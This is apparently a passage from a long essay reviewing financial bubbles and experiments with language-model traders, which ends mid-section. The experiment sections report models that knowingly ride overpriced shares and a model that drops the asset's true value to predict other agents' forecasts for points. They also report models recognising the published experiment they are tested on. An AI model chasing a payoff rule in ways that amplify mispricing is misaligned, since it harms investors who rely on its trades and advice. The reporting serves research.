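The South Sea Company took over much of the British government's debt in 1720, and its share price rose several times over before collapsing that autumn. In *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, Temin and Voth (2004) followed the daily trades of Hoare's Bank, a small private bank in London whose ledgers survive. They argue that the bank knew the shares were overpriced and bought them to profit from the rising price.

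Temin and Voth put the bank's profit at over £28,000, at a time when a middle-class family could live comfortably on £200 a year. Their later article, *Banking as an emerging technology* (Temin and Voth, 2006), gives the partners' capital in 1720 as £39,608, so the profit was about 70 per cent of what they had invested in the bank.

The bank's accounts for 24 June 1720 listed South Sea shares as 14 per cent of its assets. The clerks had valued them at about £250 each, roughly what the bank had paid. At the market price of £765, they would have been about a third of the assets. This was a large bet for the partners, who were liable for the bank's debts with everything they owned. They sold while the price was still high, and in November 1721 they took more than £27,000 of trading profits out of the business.

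The case rules out some of the usual explanations. The partners traded with their own capital, so they did not risk losing outside investors if they missed the boom. Temin and Voth also find that limits on short selling did not constrain the bank. They infer that the bubble grew so large because sceptics had no way to coordinate their selling.

Again, it is hard to show that the partners knew the stock was overpriced. The ledgers record prices and dates, so Temin and Voth infer the partners' opinion from their behavior. The bank held more cash and precious metal than usual around this time, which could mean that the partners expected trouble or that they were cautious by habit. Other historians doubt that there was an obvious error to recognize. Temin and Voth mention the economist Peter Garber, who regards the South Sea episode as a market working reasonably well under uncertainty.

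Survivorship bias is a bigger problem. Most of the goldsmith-bankers in London's West End in 1700 had left the business by 1725, and Temin and Voth themselves call Hoare's untypical for having lasted. A bank that tried the same thing but sold a month too late would probably have failed, and its ledgers would probably have been lost.

Timing also mattered greatly for other investors in 1720. According to *Financial History* (2018), Isaac Newton sold his shares early in the year, later bought back in at about double the price, and lost heavily. The publisher Thomas Guy, who thought the shares overpriced all along, sold at an average of £420, about half the eventual peak, and kept a fortune. Guy also bet that the price would stop rising by selling call options, which gave others the right to buy shares from him at a fixed price. He lost money on this bet because the options expired about a month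 before the price collapsed.

### Errors that professionals did correct

Bubbles are the cases in which correction failed, so studying only bubbles would give a distorted picture of what professional investors do. Most of the mispricing they look for is much less dramatic. Economists call a measurable feature of shares an anomaly if it predicts higher returns than the risk seems to justify. A familiar example is a low share price relative to the company's assets.

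McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the years each study covered, returns were 26 per cent lower between the end of those years and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. A predictor that had earned 10 per cent a year in the original study would then have earned 7.4 per cent a year until publication and 4.2 per cent afterwards.

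The comparison is useful because publication changes what traders know without changing the companies. Some of the original findings must have been flukes, and flukes fade as soon as new data come in, before anybody has read the article, so the first drop gives an upper limit on how much of the decline they explain. The further drop is what one would expect if traders read the research and bought the underpriced shares. Returns held up better among shares that were risky and hard to trade, where Shleifer and Vishny would expect correction to be weakest.

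Hedge funds look much better in research on stock market anomalies than they did in the technology boom. *Smart Money, Dumb Money, and Capital Market Anomalies* (Akbas, Armstrong and colleagues, 2015) found that money flowing into mutual funds tended to make anomalies worse, while money flowing into hedge funds tended to shrink them. *Hedge Funds and Stock Price Formation* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that hedge funds were more likely than other institutions to own and buy underpriced shares, and that the mispricing tended to shrink afterwards. The funds may have helped correct the prices, or they may just have been good at picking shares whose mispricing was about to shrink anyway.

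Short sellers have a similar record. Boehmer and Wu (2013) found in *Short Selling and the Price Discovery Process* that prices reflected public information sooner when short sellers were more active. For instance, share prices usually keep falling for weeks after a company reports disappointing profits, and more short selling reduced this drift.

The two sets of results can be reconciled by considering whether a fund could hedge its position. The anomaly studies compare shares with one another. A fund that thinks one share is too cheap and a similar one too expensive can buy the first and short the second. If enthusiasm then lifts the whole market, the gain on one roughly covers the loss on the other. Brunnermeier and Nagel point out that in 1999 nothing resembled the technology sector closely enough to offset the risk of shorting it. The same hedge fund could therefore sensibly correct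 small pricing errors between shares while investing in a sector that was overpriced as a whole.

### When too many traders use the same strategy

In his presidential address to the American Finance Association, *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, Stein (2009) gave two reasons to doubt that more money in skilled hands would correct mispricing.

The first is crowding. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from 60 to 70, but investors are slow to react and the price rises only to 64. Some traders exploit this delay by buying whenever a price has risen, a strategy called momentum. If six of them buy and each adds 1 to the price, it reaches 70 and the error is corrected. If twelve buy, the price reaches 76, which is as far above the share's value as 64 was below it.

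None of the twelve can tell that this is happening, because a price that has risen looks the same whether it is below 70 or above it. Traders who compare the price with an estimate of value can see the gap close as others buy, so they stop at 70 however many of them there are. Stein calls strategies like momentum "unanchored".

Stein's second reason is borrowing. A fund that borrows to enlarge its position considers the risk that it will have to sell at a bad time, but it has no reason to consider the harm its forced sale would do to other funds holding the same shares, some of which may then have to sell too. As a result, the funds can end up with too much debt as a group even if each borrows an amount that is sensible for itself.

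Crowding is hard to observe because funds keep their positions private. *Comomentum* (Lou and Polk, 2022) measures it indirectly. If many traders are buying shares that have recently risen, those shares should move together more than their businesses would explain. Lou and Polk therefore removed the part of weekly returns that common market factors account for, then measured how closely the remaining returns moved together among recent winners and, separately, among recent losers.

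When this measure was low, momentum traders made money and the prices they had pushed up stayed up, as expected if their trades helped prices catch up with slow-moving news. When it was high, the strategy tended to crash later and its gains reversed, which suggests that the traders had pushed prices too far. Momentum trading corrected pricing errors when few people used it and created them when many did, though many of the traders were probably the same in both cases.

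Lou and Polk ran a similar test on traders who buy cheap shares and sell expensive ones, and found no such reversal. Stein's argument implies this result, since these traders have an anchor. The measure is imperfect because shares can move together for reasons other than traders crowding into them, and no statistical adjustment accounts for all of them. But these other causes wouldn't obviously produce reversals in one strategy and not the other.

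### The AI share boom

Shares in companies that build AI or supply its chips and data centres rose so much in 2025 that investors began to compare them with the technology shares of 1999. In Bank of America's October 2025 survey of fund managers, 54 per cent said AI shares were in a bubble. Yet the managers held unusually little cash, an average of 3.8 per cent of their portfolios, and on balance held more shares than normal.

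Unlike the 1999 records, a survey provides direct statements of what professionals believe, but it is weaker evidence of what they do. The averages don't show whether the managers who saw a bubble stayed invested or moved into other shares. Those who kept AI shares may have been riding the bubble, but clients also compare most managers with a market index. When a few companies make up a large part of that index, a manager who owns none of them risks losing the job, as Robertson did.

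In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, traders stay in a bubble partly because they don't know how many others have noticed it. The survey fits poorly with that explanation, because Bank of America published the share of managers who had noticed, and it was more than half. If these managers were riding the bubble, they were uncertain about when the others would sell, which is closer to the bubbles that Araujo and Doblas-Madrid describe.

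People disagree about whether AI shares are a bubble because the answer depends on future profits, and informed estimates of those vary enormously. Many professionals said the same about internet shares in 1999, and they were wrong about the shares, though right about the technology. The comparison is therefore worth taking seriously, but it can't settle what AI companies are worth.

### Which errors were corrected and which were ridden

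A clear measure of value made correction more likely. Traders who bought cheap shares and sold expensive ones could tell when they had traded enough, unlike momentum traders. In 1720 and 1999, nobody had an estimate of value that would persuade a doubter. But the six subsidiaries had about as clear a measure of value as markets ever offer, and institutions still bought them until twelve days before the end. Knowing the value evidently isn't enough to correct a price when buyers can soon resell for more.

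Being able to hedge seems to have mattered at least as much. The pricing errors that hedge funds reduced were mostly differences between similar shares, and a patient trader could hold a position in those through a shift in market sentiment. Anyone betting against a whole sector, or against the South Sea Company, also had to predict when prices would fall. Guy, with his options, and Robertson, with his fund, both got the timing wrong by about a month.

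The technology boom also differed from a small anomaly in its supply of new buyers. Individuals kept buying after the peak, so professionals could sell to them. A small anomaly attracts few enthusiasts, so a trader who bought an overpriced share hoping to resell it would have trouble finding a buyer.

Institutions as a whole had far more than enough money to stop the technology boom, but they bought technology shares. This makes a shortage of skilled money a less convincing explanation for why the boom continued. Hedge funds could hardly have stopped it alone, since they managed at most $200 billion at the start of 2000, when all Nasdaq shares were worth more than $5 trillion. Investors who feared the cost of short selling could also have bet against the sector with options, but according to research that Griffin and colleagues cite, sophisticated investors generally didn't.

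## Language-model traders in experimental markets

Language models can write down their reasoning as they trade, unlike the fund managers of 1999, and in a laboratory the experimenters know what the asset is worth. The first such markets gave reassuring results.

### Markets that stayed close to value

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a design well known for producing bubbles among human traders. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, cash earns 5 per cent interest and each share pays either 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average payment of 0.7 divided by the 5 per cent interest rate is also 14, so a share is worth 14 throughout. Interest keeps adding to the traders' cash, so they can afford ever higher prices.

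Nineteen of the markets had human traders. Each of the others had 20 copies of a single model, with three markets for each of six models. The root-mean-square gap between the price and 14, which gives large errors extra weight, was 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 with GPT-4o. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, with a gap of 4.2. GPT-3.5 pushed the price up steadily without a crash, and the gap was 5.1. The average price in the human markets was off by 20.7, about four times as much as in the worst of the model markets.

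Henning and colleagues then put four copies of each of the six models into one market. The price stayed near 14 in two of three runs. A bubble formed in the third, but it peaked lower than the average bubble in human markets. The models' average final wealth ranged only from 669 to 690, and an agent that never traded would have ended with about 674. Traders gain little from knowing a share's value when the price is already close to it, and GPT-4o, which had priced the share well when trading with its own copies, finished with 671.

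### Models that ignore the crowd

People also make collective errors by herding, which means trading with the crowd regardless of their own information. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models do the same. They repeated a 2009 experiment that had used 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

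The asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. In one version, the market maker who sets the price knows that all the traders are informed, and adjusts the price correctly after every trade. Traders then always do best by following their own signal, buying if it is good and selling if it is bad. The models did so in 61 per cent of decisions and the professionals in 46 per cent.

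In the other version, the market maker sees only a 15 per cent chance that anything has happened to the asset, so the price moves too little after each trade. A trader who has received a signal knows that something has happened, and should sometimes follow earlier trades even when they contradict the signal. The models followed their own signals 97 per cent of the time and never herded, while the professionals followed theirs 51 per cent of the time and herded in about 6 per cent of decisions.

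Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could mean fewer bubbles caused by herding. But the models avoided the crowd's errors by ignoring its information as well. Herding would have been the most profitable choice in 37 per cent of their decisions, and they never chose it in those cases. In one market, four purchases and one sale had raised the price to about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad signal left a 30 per cent chance that the asset would be worth 100, so it was worth 30 on average and the model should sell. This ignored what the four buyers presumably knew. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 on average even after a bad signal, so selling at 62 would have pushed the price away from the best available estimate.

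Language-model traders could also learn to herd. Hansen and Lee told the models in the prompt when herding would be profitable. The models then herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0. A trading firm would have a strong reason to give its agents similar guidance.

The models' good behaviour also depended on the colours of the signals. They did equally well when green stood for good news and red for bad. With the colours reversed, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99 to 51 per cent, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news or sold on good news.

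### Six forecasters and an asset worth 60

The most informative of these experiments for the question of amplification is the one in *Machine Spirits*, by Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues. It repeats a 2008 experiment in which six people forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays 3 a period on average and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so its fundamental value is 60. The forecasters know both numbers and can work this out. They are not told how their forecasts determine the price, which is

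price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05, or 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1. Each one-point rise in the average forecast therefore raises the price by 1/1.05, or about 0.95, as in the Amsterdam markets where the price followed the forecasts.

The important difference from the Amsterdam market is that forecasters here must predict the next price before seeing the current one, so anyone who expects a trend to continue must extend it by two steps. Suppose the price has just gone from 60 to 62 and everyone expects each rise to match the last. In the Amsterdam market, the next prices would be 63.8, 65.4 and 66.6, and the trend would eventually die out. In this market, they would be 65.7, 72.5 and 84.9, and the rises would keep growing.

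Forecasters earn points for accuracy:

points = 1300 − (1300/49) × error²

A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and one that is off by 7 or more earns nothing. The experimenters reject forecasts above 1,000, but participants learn of this limit only if they try to exceed it.

### Which models make bubbles

Saxena and colleagues first ran markets with six copies of the same model, using 15 models in all. They counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods.

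| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 100% | 430 | 913 |
| OLMO-Think (Ai2) | 17 | 100% | 425 | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 |
| People, 2008 | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 6 | 100% | 145 | 810 |
| GPT-4o Mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 0% | 76 | 95 |
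| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (Google) | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 |

Seven of the models, including GPT-4o Mini, produced no bubbles but forecast badly in other ways. At least 79 per cent of the agents built on each of these models had a measurable bias. Prices stayed fairly low because the agents extended trends weakly, often in a straight line, and seldom because they had worked out the value. Only GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash settled on 60 or very close to it.

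Saxena and colleagues ranked the models by their average score on three tests of mathematics and science, and measured how steeply each one continued the same gently rising series of prices. Most of the bubbles came from models with middling scores, which also tended to continue the series steeply. These models could detect that a rise was accelerating and extrapolate the acceleration, but they did not estimate what the asset was worth.

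With only 15 models, this pattern is suggestive at best, and o3 fits it poorly. It was OpenAI's leading reasoning model for part of 2025, yet it produced a bubble in every run.

The evidence from Qwen3-14B is cleaner, because users can turn its reasoning on or off without changing anything else about the model. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. Saxena and colleagues then kept reasoning off but prompted the model to consider curves and exponential growth, and bubbles formed in 52 per cent of another 40 runs. For this model, extra thinking improved extrapolation but did not lead it to the asset's fundamental value, so the collective error became much larger.

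Gemini-3-Flash's perfect record in these markets can't show whether it was forecasting the value or predicting the other traders' forecasts. When a model trades with copies of itself and they all forecast 60, that forecast is correct for both.

### Six different models in one market

The two kinds of accuracy diverge when the forecasters differ. Saxena and colleagues built a market from six models. On their own, two always produced bubbles (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two were biased but produced none (R1-Llama and Gemma), and two kept to fundamental value (Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini). They ran the mixed market 50 times, changing only the random seed.

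A bubble formed in 52 per cent of the runs, although only two of the six models made bubbles by themselves. The price stayed calm throughout in 30 per cent and fluctuated without reaching bubble level in the other 18 per cent. In 12 per cent of the runs, the bubble formed in the second half, after 25 fairly quiet periods. These late bubbles did not occur in 37 further runs with less randomness in the models' answers, but early and persistent ones did.

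Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini must also have raised their forecasts. If both had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 655, even with the other four forecasting the maximum of 1,000. The peaks were well above 655.

### One strong model among five trend followers

To see how a strong model adapts, Saxena and colleagues put one into a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Suppose the five always forecast 100. Under the payoff formula, if the strong model forecasts 97.7, the price is 97.7 and it earns the full 1,300 points. If it forecasts the true value of 60, the price is 91.7, which is only 6 lower, and it earns nothing.

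Both strong models began by forecasting 60, saw that this earned them little, and switched to following the trend.

| Sixth forecaster | Its points per period | Points per period for each Qwen3-14B | Periods for the bubble to form | Periods for the price to halve after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

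Gemini-3-Flash soon began to infer how the other participants were forecasting, predict their next forecasts and base its own on those predictions. It earned more than the Qwen agents around it, and the bubble rose and burst faster than in a market of six Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious. It first combined its estimate of value with the trend and only later relied on the trend alone. The bubble took longer to form, and GPT-5 Mini earned less than any other participant. A bubble still formed in every run with either model.

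This is close to a direct test of whether a more capable agent corrects a crowd. The agent that was better at predicting the crowd made the price swings sharper, but it is less clear how much this worsened the collective error. With Gemini-3-Flash in the market, the price rose slightly faster but fell back much sooner, so the asset may not have been more overpriced on average. Saxena and colleagues describe the effect as greater volatility, which their figures support.

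As in the Amsterdam markets, paying for accurate price forecasts rewarded skill at predicting the crowd, and GPT-5 Mini lost points for giving weight to the asset's true value. Nobody in the market owned the asset, so nobody lost money when it turned out to be worth 60. Stock analysts are in a similar position when clients judge them by their price forecasts for the coming months, unlike investors who have to live on the dividends.

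### Fourteen models that buy and sell

Agents who own the asset do lose money if they overpay and can't resell. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) again used the share worth 14, but ran 20 periods instead of 30 and tested 14 models, some newer and some older. Some of their markets had 20 copies of one model, and others had 12 agents from each of two models. The table shows the typical gap between price and value for half the models.

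| Model | Alone | Sharing the market with another model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |

Results vary greatly between models, and the differences don't follow general ability or age in any simple way. Llama 3.1 produced large bubbles and the newer Llama 3.3 almost none, though both come from the same company and have the same number of parameters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than its predecessor.

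In mixed markets, the mispricing was often between the levels the two models produced separately. Adding DeepSeek V3, for example, brought it well below the level that GPT-4o Mini reached alone. In other pairings, it was about as bad as with the more bubble-prone model alone. The trading rules help explain this. Agents can't sell short, so 12 agents who know the value can sell only the 48 shares they start with. The other 12 agents begin with 1,200 in cash, enough to buy all 48 shares at 22 each, for a total of 1,056. The sellers would make a good profit, but once they had sold all their shares, they could not lower the price further.

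These results conflict with the earlier ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had typical gaps of 0.7 and 0.9 in Henning and colleagues' markets, but 4.3 and 5.3 in Ouyang and Sui's. The share is the same, and Ouyang and Sui even tell the models that it is always worth exactly 14. The number of periods and much of the wording differ, but nobody has shown which difference matters. A finding that a particular model "trades rationally" therefore applies to that model under one set of instructions and may not hold under another.

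The agents' forecasts help explain how their bubbles grew. When the latest period's return was one percentage point higher, they expected about half a point more return over the next ten periods, although the share's underlying value never changed. They also traded on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. Surveys find only a weak link between what people expect from the stock market and how much they invest in it. This inertia may protect human markets from some of investors' mistakes.

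### Written plans to ride the bubble

The agents wrote down plans and lessons in every period, a kind of evidence that the records from 1999 lack. Ouyang and Sui had another language model score these notes from 0 to 1 for each of 20 ways of thinking that economists associate with bubbles. The score for planning to ride the bubble was 0.21 higher on average when the share traded above 14 than when it didn't, and the score for following momentum was 0.18 higher. Agents also wrote slightly more about the difficulty of knowing when others would sell, the central uncertainty in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model.

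Ouyang and Sui infer that the agents often knew the share was overpriced and took part anyway. The notes predict the orders, since agents whose plans mentioned buying more often than selling were much more likely to buy. But the comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because an agent can hardly write about reselling an overpriced share when the share isn't overpriced, and any price above 14, even 15, counted as a bubble. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what drives a model's choices, as with the GPT-3.5 agent whose notes didn't match its forecast.

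### Changing the instructions

A better test is to change how the agents think and see whether the price changes. Ouyang and Sui did this by giving every agent in the market the same added instructions, which encouraged or discouraged one way of thinking at a time. The results below appear to be average prices. The share was worth 14, and its price averaged 17.0 without added instructions.

| Way of thinking | Encouraged | Discouraged |
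|---|---|---|
| Buying an overpriced share to resell it | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Following momentum | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Believing in a new era | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Extending past price changes | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Fear of losses | 14.1 | 16.8 |

A few sentences encouraging agents to ride the bubble raised the average overpricing from 3 to 8, and a few sentences discouraging it cut the overpricing to 1.4. Several other instructions, such as those about herding, made no clear difference.

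Ouyang and Sui describe the discouraging prompts as removing biases, and suggest that regulators could require something similar in commercial trading agents. But fear of losses is also a bias, and encouraging it brought the price almost exactly to 14 (last row of the table), presumably because it made agents reluctant to overpay. The prompts helped by making agents less willing to buy above value, whether through better reasoning or through a second bias that offset the first.

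It also matters that everyone in the market received the instruction. Whether one firm would give it to its own agent depends on how the agent earns money. In this market, an agent profits by selling a share for 22 when the experimenters will redeem it for 14. In the forecasting market, an agent that stuck to the value while five others followed the trend would earn almost nothing.

More thinking time is another possible remedy. According to Ouyang and Sui, Cartea and colleagues (2026) had language models play sequential bubble games, in which players decide in turn whether to buy, and found that greater reasoning effort reduced speculation without ending it. With Qwen3-14B, by contrast, turning reasoning on created the bubbles. The results may differ because the tasks do. In a game like Moinas and Pouget's with a cap on the price, each further step of reasoning gives players another reason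 not to buy. In the forecasting market, a model that thinks harder about recent prices may only fit a steeper curve to them.

### Models that have read about the experiment

The 2008 forecasting experiment was published, so the models' training data may include descriptions of it. Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions and asked where they came from. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini, o3 and Gemini-3-Flash all named the original study, and Gemini-2.5-Flash could describe its main finding. The other ten models showed no sign of recognising it. When o3 took part in the experiment, it used the word "laboratory" in 311 of its 1,800 explanations.

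All three models that held to 60 are among the five that recognised something, so their record is weaker evidence of skill at valuation, although dividing 3 by 0.05 is easy without having read the study. Recognition doesn't seem to push models in a consistent direction, since o3 also named the study and made a bubble every time. No model copied the original results either. When Saxena and colleagues asked how high the bubbles had gone, the models generally guessed between 100 and 300, but the true peak was close to 1,000.

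Recognition of the study is a more serious problem for the test with five trend followers. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the pricing equation, which is not in the instructions, while Qwen3-14B showed no familiarity with it. Some of Gemini's advantage may therefore come from prior knowledge of the experiment rather than skill at predicting the other agents. GPT-5 Mini also recognised the study but earned less than the Qwen models, so recognition alone was not enough to produce an advantage.

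The experiment with the share worth 14 raises similar doubts. Its design derives from a famous 1988 experiment, and Ouyang and Sui acknowledge that the models' training text probably includes descriptions of that experiment and textbook accounts of the biases they measured. They argue that no single agent could produce the market-wide patterns from memory. Their prompt experiments are stronger evidence against memorisation, because a model that was only repeating a known result would not change its behaviour so readily.

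### Few runs and old models

Most of the commercial models had six runs each in *Machine Spirits* and three in Henning and colleagues' study. Six runs without a bubble are statistically compatible with a model that produces one in up to 39 per cent of markets. The small samples matter little for Gemini-3-Flash, whose price never moved from 60, but they do matter for mixed markets, where the outcome varies from run to run. Three runs with one bubble are too few to estimate how often a mixture of models produces one. The 50 mixed-market runs in *Machine Spirits* are enough, but they all use the same six models, and Saxena and colleagues point out that other mixtures can behave quite differently. With five Qwens and one other model, for instance, a bubble was certain.

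All of these models have since been superseded, and it is hard to extrapolate from the differences between older and newer ones. Newer models priced the asset better within the Llama family and slightly worse within the Claude family. In the forecasting experiment, the newest models were the best at keeping their forecasts near the asset's value when grouped with copies of themselves, but both of those that Saxena and colleagues tested stopped doing so among trend followers. A still better forecaster would have at least as much reason to switch, because switching would earn it points. It might also switch earlier and more accurately, but only new runs could show whether that would sharpen the bubble further or end it sooner.

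The experiments also had no human traders. In the mixed markets, strong models traded only with weaker models, but on a real exchange they would also trade with people and older trading programs. In the 2008 experiment, people took about 16 periods to build a bubble and 3 to lose half of it, while Qwen3-14B took 7 periods to build one and 9 to lose half. A model that has learned to predict other models might misjudge when human traders will sell.

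### Models and real money

Language models already influence real investors. A 2025 survey by Lloyds Banking Group, which Saxena and colleagues cite, found that 56 per cent of British adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. Of those who used AI, 37 per cent did so for investment research and recommendations. A study by Cheng and colleagues (2025), which Hansen and Lee cite, used ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment and found that investors rely on ChatGPT enough to affect their trading and market outcomes. The people in these studies make the final decision themselves, so they are better evidence about AI advice than about AI traders.

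The Alpha Arena trial came closer to autonomous trading. In October 2025 its organiser, Nof1, gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade in real markets, all with the same prompt. Accounts of that size are too small to move the price of anything widely traded. The trial can therefore show whether a model makes money, but not whether its trading would enlarge a bubble or how other traders would respond if it did.

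## Errors that capable models share

Riders and manipulators profit from other people's mistakes, but a collective error can also last when every agent wants to get the price right, because they may all misjudge the truth in the same way. Each agent can then become more accurate while the crowd's average estimate gets worse.

### What averaging can't remove

Suppose that N agents each estimate what a share is worth. Each agent's errors average zero and have variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average estimate is the sum of all the agents' variances and all the covariances between them, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

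variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks toward zero as more agents join. The second term doesn't contain N, so it stays the same. The table gives the typical error of the average when each agent alone is typically off by 10.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

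When ρ is 0.5, ten thousand agents are about as accurate as two independent ones.

An upgrade can therefore make each agent more accurate and the crowd less accurate. Suppose a new model cuts the variance of each agent's errors from 100 to 60 but raises the correlation between agents' errors from 0.3 to 0.6. The floor on the variance of the crowd's average error rises from 30 to 36, and a crowd of eight or more agents is less accurate than before.

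The formula assumes that errors average zero. If all the agents err in the same direction, averaging removes none of that shared bias. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports such a bias in live trading calls. The models couldn't communicate, yet they tended to agree, and their shared error was too much optimism.

### Seven models and 64 trading scenarios

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether correlation rises with capability. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They had each model answer every scenario five times and averaged the answers. For each model, they then fitted a straight line relating its trades to the gap between price and value. They call the part of a trade that the line explains "corrective",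 because it pushes the price toward value, and the rest "non-corrective".

Among the 21 pairs that the seven models form, the remainders were more alike when the pair's average capability was higher. Capability here means general ability, measured either by an exam called MMLU-Pro or by users' votes on the website Chatbot Arena, neither of which tests trading. A regression on average capability and whether both models came from the same company explained 58 per cent of the variation in similarity with the exam scores and 48 per cent with the votes. Coming from the same company made no significant difference.

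The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and the floor was 0.010. About half of the variance would therefore remain in a crowd of any size, which puts ρ at about 0.48.

A shared tendency does no harm if it moves agents toward the correct answer. Ross and colleagues simulated a market where copies of one model traded alongside noise traders in a stock worth first 100, then 120, then 90. The price stayed closer to the stock's value when the models made up more of the market. When they made up the whole market, the remaining error was about 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This order is the reverse of their ranking on the exam. The models that did better in the market simply traded more in response to a given gap between price and value.

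In another test, every agent read eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only models in the market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Every order moved the price toward value when the commentary was harmless, but with the false commentary only 68 per cent of orders did so for Gemini, 54 for Haiku and 42 for Sonnet.

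### Doubts about the experiment

The 21 pairs are much weaker evidence than 21 independent observations, because each model appears in six of them. One erratic weak model would lower six correlations, and an ordinary regression would treat these as six separate pieces of evidence that weaker models are less alike. Resampling whole models instead of pairs would give a more accurate, and probably much wider, margin of error.

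The remainder can also include behavior that isn't a mistake. Suppose that every good model buys more as the gap widens but stops at some sensible limit, and also gives a little weight to analysts' opinions. A straight line fitted to the gap captures neither the limit nor the analysts' influence, so both end up in the remainder and make the good models look as though they share an error.

Weaker models may also be less consistent. If random variation makes up half of the remainder for each of two models, their measured correlation is half what it would otherwise be. Averaging five answers reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it, so some of the apparent rise in correlation could come from stronger models being more consistent.

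The false commentary told agents to trade on the lower estimate of value, so they may have been following instructions more than making a shared misjudgement. A lone trader who believed the comments would have made the same trades. Real agents do read the same news, though, and a few traders who hadn't seen the comments, or didn't believe them, could have pushed the price back. Each market had copies of only one model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would have included such traders. It also never varied the correlation between agents while keeping their skill the same, which would directly test whether correlation causes the mispricing.

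### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a second data set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

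Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Higher accuracy separately increased agreement. In the first data set, two models whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average chose the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with 130 models. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions, just because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

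κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The score κ is 0 for unrelated models and rises as models make more of the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared each model with similarly accurate models from other developers and found that κ was higher among the more accurate models.

Correlated errors also appear when models estimate quantities or probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.77 on average. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an event that everybody thought unlikely happens, even independent forecasts are all wrong in the same direction.

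Weaker models can also make highly correlated errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities, and their errors correlated at 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 after adjustments for extreme values and for the size of the quantities. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) even found that, across 62 tasks, errors were less correlated between the two best models, Claude and Gemini (0.12), than among a group of weaker models (0.90).

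### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

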